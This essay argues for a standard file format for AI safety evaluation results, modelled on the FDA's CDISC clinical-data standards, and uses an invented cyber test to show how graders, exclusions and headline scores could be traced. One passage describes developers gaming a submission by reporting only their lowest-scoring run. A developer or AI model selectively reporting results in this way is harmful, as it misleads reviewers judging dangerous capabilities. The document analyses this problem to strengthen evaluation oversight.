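A standard form would have a field for the token limit, and a developer who left it blank would have to explain why. Drug companies already use a standard format when they ask the FDA to approve a drug. They all submit every patient's results in tables with the same layout and column names, and the FDA's reviewers can recalculate the reported figures from them. AI safety evaluations have no equivalent, although several groups have built parts of one.

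### How the clinical format works

The standards come from the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit organisation. Its Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) covers the data as the trial collected them. It has a separate table for each kind of data, such as patients' characteristics, side effects, laboratory results or vital signs. A missing measurement can have a row too. If a nurse never took a patient's blood pressure, the row has the status "NOT DONE" and can give the reason, so nobody mistakes the gap for a reading of zero.

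Statisticians rarely calculate results directly from these tables. They first calculate values such as the change in a patient's blood pressure since the start of the trial, decide which patients count in which analysis, and sometimes estimate a missing value. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) covers the tables they produce, which mark estimated values and flag the rows that count towards each result. A reviewer should be able to get from an ADaM table to a reported figure with a single statistical procedure.

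A machine-readable file in a format called Define-XML describes every table and column. It gives each variable's meaning, allowed values and source, and explains how the company calculated any derived variables. A written reviewer's guide covers whatever doesn't fit in a table, such as departures from the standard.

Suppose a company reports that its drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average. The reviewer opens the ADaM table and finds the rows used to calculate that average. One row shows a fall of 10 points for patient 1042 at week 12 and links to the SDTM row with the original reading of 138. The Define-XML file contains the formula for the fall. The reviewer can trace any other patient's result the same way, without asking the company. An inspector who doubts a reading can visit the hospital and check the patient's chart.

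### Nineteen years from volunteers to a mandate

A group of volunteers started CDISC in 1997, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2000. In 2004 it published a version of SDTM for submissions, and the FDA announced that it would accept data in that form. Companies could still use their own formats for another 12 years. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA the power to require standard electronic data, and the agency issued its final guidance in December 2014. The requirement applied to studies that started after 17 December 2016, so companies had two years to prepare. Since September 2021, the FDA has automatically rejected submissions that lack certain basic files, such as the table of patients or the Define-XML file.

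The automatic check confirms only that the files are there, so a company that had invented all its data could pass it. But it guarantees that reviewers have something to examine.

AI evaluations share only some of the conditions that made this work. Drug trials resemble one another, and nearly all of them record patients' ages, doses, side effects and laboratory results. Companies can put data that doesn't fit in supplementary tables, and CDISC publishes extra guides for particular diseases. The FDA also expected data on individual patients long before it required this layout, so companies were arguing about the format rather than about whether to hand over the data. The FDA's power to refuse an application probably mattered most, because a drug company can't sell its product in the United States without approval, and formatting the data costs little compared with losing those sales.

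### One attempt, from log to headline score

Most of the clinical files have a clear counterpart in the invented cyber test:

| Clinical submission | Counterpart in the invented test |
|---|---|
| Patient's chart | Full log of one attempt |
| SDTM table | One row per attempt, with what happened and the grader's original score |
| ADaM table | The same attempts after exclusions and corrections |
| Define-XML file | Meaning of every column, grader version, rules for exclusions and averages |
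| Reviewer's guide | Notes on broken tasks, restarted machines and anything unusual |

Log 317 is one of the 440 failures. With five attempts per task, it is the second attempt at task 64. Suppose the model broke into the server and found the hidden string, but submitted it with a full stop at the end. The grader required an exact match, so it gave the attempt a zero.

| Stage | Record of attempt 317 |
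|---|---|
| Log | Every command and reply, ending with the right string and a full stop |
| Collected row | Task 64, attempt 2, ended by submitting an answer, 1.4 million tokens, grader's score 0, hash of the log |
| Analysis row | Task 64, attempt 2, counts towards the main result, final score 0, link to the collected row |
| Headline score | 60 successes / 500 attempts counted = 12% |

A reviewer would follow the table from the bottom up. The analysis rows add up to 60 successes, so the arithmetic is right. The reviewer then picks out the failures that ended with a submitted answer, because a wrong verdict is more likely there than in an attempt that ran out of tokens. Log 317 contains the right string, so the reviewer changes the final score in the analysis row to 1, adds a code for the reason and leaves the grader's original 0 in the collected row. The headline score becomes 61 out of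 500, or 12.2%.

Keeping two tables makes such changes visible. If the developer overwrote the score in a single table, nobody could tell a correction from tampering. Two tables would also have made OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra easier to check. The collected table would list the refusals as refusals, and the analysis table would have one column that counts them as failures and another that counts them as correct. Readers could calculate both the 63.33% and the 90% from the same 60 rows and see which questions the model refused.

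A developer can repeat the cyber test over a weekend, whereas a company can't easily abandon a trial with 500 patients and quietly start another. An AI submission therefore also needs a list of every run on the same tasks, with the purpose of each run.

### The formats that already exist

UK AISI's Inspect nearly provides the bottom layer, because its log file already holds the settings, attempts and scores of a run. But it covers only tests run in Inspect. Stanford's HELM software spreads similar information over up to five files.

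Harbor, a test framework for agents, has the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, which records an attempt as a numbered list of steps. Each step contains the model's message, its tool calls and the results of those calls. The record can also link to a subagent's separate record.

Every Eval Ever, the shared format by Batzner and colleagues, is meant to sit above all such software. A record describes one run in five blocks:

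| Block | What it covers | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether they also made the model | The developer tested its own model |
| Model | Name, and the provider or inference engine | Model name, developer's own servers |
| Configuration | Sampling settings, tools, limits, test environment | Command line, 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Results | Score, metric, direction, uncertainty | 12%, success rate over attempts |
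| Item-level data (optional) | Prompts, answers or messages, scores, token use, errors | 500 rows in a separate file |

The main record can store a checksum and row count for the item-level file, so a reviewer would notice if 12 rows had disappeared. Each row can also include a hash of the question and its reference answer, which would expose a case like Entity-Matching, where two runs of supposedly the same test had no questions in common.

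The format still has gaps for safety tests. It has no dedicated column for the attempt number or for exclusions. Developers could put both in a general field for extra information, but they would probably name them differently, and reviewers would again have to read each company's notes. The results block also has a field for whether a lower score is better. In a test of dangerous capabilities, one developer might answer yes because a low score is reassuring, while another might answer no because a low score means a weaker model.

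These gaps follow partly from how Batzner and colleagues chose the fields. They collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110. They included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary, and others could be expected to supply it. These criteria are good for getting people to use a format but less suited to making developers disclose information they don't yet share, such as the hours their staff spent on elicitation.

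### How full the records are

By 4 May 2026, the Every Eval Ever collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with more than 200,000 results from 31 source formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field had an entry, giving every format equal weight:

| Field | Average share of records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
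| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

The 27% figure for the inference platform overstates how often it is reported, because every format counts equally regardless of how many runs it covers. Only about 1% of individual runs include the platform. More than 70% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers often omit such details.

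A shared format can't recover settings that nobody wrote down. The format from Batzner and colleagues also allows incomplete records. It requires little more than the model, the source, the test software, the metric and the score, so somebody could turn the invented sentence "12%, below our 20% threshold" into a valid record in a few minutes. They kept the list short because strict requirements would have excluded most existing results. That makes sense for a public collection, but a safety submission should require many more fields.

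Automatic conversion can also change results. If the converter for EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness finds no numerical score for an item, it enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong. If 40 of the 500 invented attempts had crashed before grading and a converter treated them this way, the score would be 12% (60 of 500) instead of 13% (60 of the 460 graded attempts). The converter for Inspect instead compares the answer with the reference answer, which amounts to using a different grader. A status like SDTM's "NOT DONE" would avoid both problems.

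### Cards and guidance

Two proposals with similar names deal with how to present results. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, is a working online tool. It combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only the developer has reported, and scores that aren't comparable. Its framework draws on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

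Its most useful idea for safety claims is to give every score a full path. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, shows that the score is the accuracy reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis on the advanced part of a 500-problem version. In the invented test, the path for the 12% would end in "success rate over attempts", and the path for the 40% would end in "tasks solved at least once in five".

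Reuel and colleagues don't require evaluators to fill in every field, and they argue that forms people must complete by hand have rarely caught on. The tool therefore collects existing documentation. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and proposes a short set of tables for developers to fill in, covering the languages tested, the capability and safety results, and any outside risk assessments. The cards are meant to be easy to write, read and find, but the paper's examples show how little such a summary may contain. The card for one version of OLMo 2, an open model, gives a single safety score of 80.6 without naming the metric. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability benchmarks and has nothing under safety.

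A reviewer couldn't regrade anything from such a card, although its empty boxes could help a buyer compare models. A submission format should still copy one part of the proposal by Dhar and colleagues, who want every report to come with a way to challenge its claims, a named team that has to respond, and published deadlines.

The US government has contributed voluntary guidance on method. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its own guidance on NIST AI 800-2 and still linked to the draft.

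NIST also set out templates for describing datasets and models in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), and asked readers how to fit information about testing into them. So in September 2025, even where to put test results in such a standard was an open question.

| Format or guidance | Status | What a reviewer of the invented test would still lack |
|---|---|---|
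| Inspect logs | In use | Runs that the developer made with other software or left out |
| Every Eval Ever | In use, still changing | Grading code, scaffold code, standard columns for exclusions |
| Evaluation Cards | Working online tool | Anything the developer hasn't published |
| EvalCards | Preliminary proposal | Item-level data and logs |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft from January 2026, voluntary | A file format |

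### What a shared format would save

The best argument for a standard is that reviewers could build their tools once. If ten review teams each had to read 31 formats, they would need 310 converters. With a shared format, they would need only 31, which all ten teams could use. Software that searches logs for refusals, calculates error bars or finds tasks that no model solves could also be written once. Small evaluators would gain the most, because they can least afford engineers to interpret each company's files.

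The Inspect converter already handles much of the conversion, including the tools, limits, test environment, token counts, error messages and the reason each attempt ended. If a judge model did the grading, the converter also keeps the judge's name and prompt. A developer that uses Inspect could produce most of a submission automatically, which weakens the complaint that sharing records takes too much work.

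Reusing records can also be cheaper than running tests again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing about 230,000 results in their collection would cost roughly $221,000 with a mid-priced model, or 96 cents per result. They assumed short questions and answers and left out agent tests, which cost far more. At the same prices, the billion tokens of the invented test would cost $3,000 if all were input and $15,000 if all were output. A reviewer with the 500 logs could check the grading without paying to run the test again.

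Finally, a standard would make companies' results easier to compare. If three developers ran the same 100 tasks and each submitted a row per attempt, a reviewer could quickly see whether one had excluded 20 tasks that the other two counted.

### Where a form would fail

Agents keep changing, unlike blood pressure readings, which look much as they did in 1997. A format designed for chatbots would have no field for recording that the scaffold had replaced the first half of a conversation with a summary. Batzner and colleagues handle such changes with numbered versions of their format, which add fields and leave old records valid. This should work for new details, though reviewers will always be a little behind the newest agents.

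Tests with several agents are harder to accommodate, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format only partly supports them. Each item-level row has one model and one list of messages, which doesn't suit a run in which Claude Fable 5 handed some requests to Opus 4.8, or the invented setup in which three copies of the model check one another's plans. When agents work at the same time, a single list also doesn't show what each one knew when it acted. Links between separate records, like those in Harbor's format, are a promising start.

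A table can hold the elicitation setups and their scores, but the reasons for choosing between setups need sentences, and only an expert can judge whether "too slow and expensive" was a good reason to drop the one that scored 22%. Reuel and colleagues omitted trial runs and commitments made before a test from their cards because published documents rarely mention them, but these are some of the most important records for a claim of low capability.

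A standard record doesn't require a standard test, though other objections confuse the two. Two developers can use completely different prompts and still record them in the same column, just as SDTM standardizes trial data without telling companies how to treat high blood pressure. When NIST (2026) introduced a framework for assessing AI systems in August, it observed that requirements and methods vary significantly between applications, which is a good reason not to make every developer use the same prompts. The Network similarly advises that grading should always be comparable, but that whether prompts and settings must be identical depends on the goal.

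Gaming is a more serious problem. A developer could fill in every field for its lowest-scoring run and never mention the others. Its submission would look more trustworthy than an honest but incomplete one, especially if a website gave it a high mark for completeness. A form can require a list of all runs but can't show that the list is complete, so reviewers should still examine submissions that fill in every field.

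### A filing that nobody can refuse

The biggest difference from drug trials is that an AI developer usually doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. In the United States, testing is voluntary. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government had published neither the framework nor the metrics it would use. Companies that haven't seen the required format can't prepare submissions to fit it, and officials would have little power to reject inadequate ones.

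The European Union's AI Office is in a position closer to the FDA's, since it receives Model Reports and the Commission can recall a model. But a developer can release a model before the AI Office accepts the report. Recalling a model because its table of attempts lacks a column would be far out of proportion, so the AI Office would need a milder penalty for bad paperwork.

A standard format can be useful even without a regulator to require it. CDISC had a working standard 12 years before the FDA made it mandatory. That gave the FDA a format to require, and the years of voluntary use gave companies time to find its faults. Large customers, insurers and auditors could create some of the same pressure by refusing to rely on results without a standard file. They would be less effective than the FDA, because a developer could look for a less demanding auditor.

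### What could be standard now

Some of the evidence is regular enough to standardise immediately, while other parts would suffer from it:

| Evidence | Ready for a standard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | Yes | Software can fill in most of it |
| One row per attempt, with score, exclusion code, token use and reason for stopping | Yes | It suits almost any test with separate tasks |
| List of all runs and their purpose | Yes | The format is easy, though checking completeness is not |
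| Logs of a single agent | Mostly | Converters exist, but the fields will need regular updates |
| Elicitation record | Partly | Setups and scores fit in a table, reasons don't |
| Logs of several agents | Not yet | Common formats handle parallel work poorly |
| Argument that the tasks resemble the real threat | No | It is a matter of judgement |

Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous work may be the easiest tests to start with, though they are among the most expensive. They have participants, groups and outcomes, so CDISC's tables would need few changes. The table that normally lists doses could list each participant's access to the model, and the results table could hold their laboratory scores. The main addition would be the conversations with the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November announcement, invites comments on a draft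 about this kind of test until 22 February. "SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence", since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a September order replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

Guidance for the other tests is less advanced than the number of documents suggests. The Network's July guidance covers automated tests, most of them capability tests, and explicitly excludes agents, safeguards, model tendencies and trials with people. The invented cyber test is an agent test, so the guidance covers it only in part. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on further practices next, particularly for agents.

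A table with one row per attempt could be standardized before that work is done. The auditors that companies are due to hire under the White House accord could all ask for the same columns. Agreeing on the columns would be easier before the audits begin than after each auditor has built its own tools.
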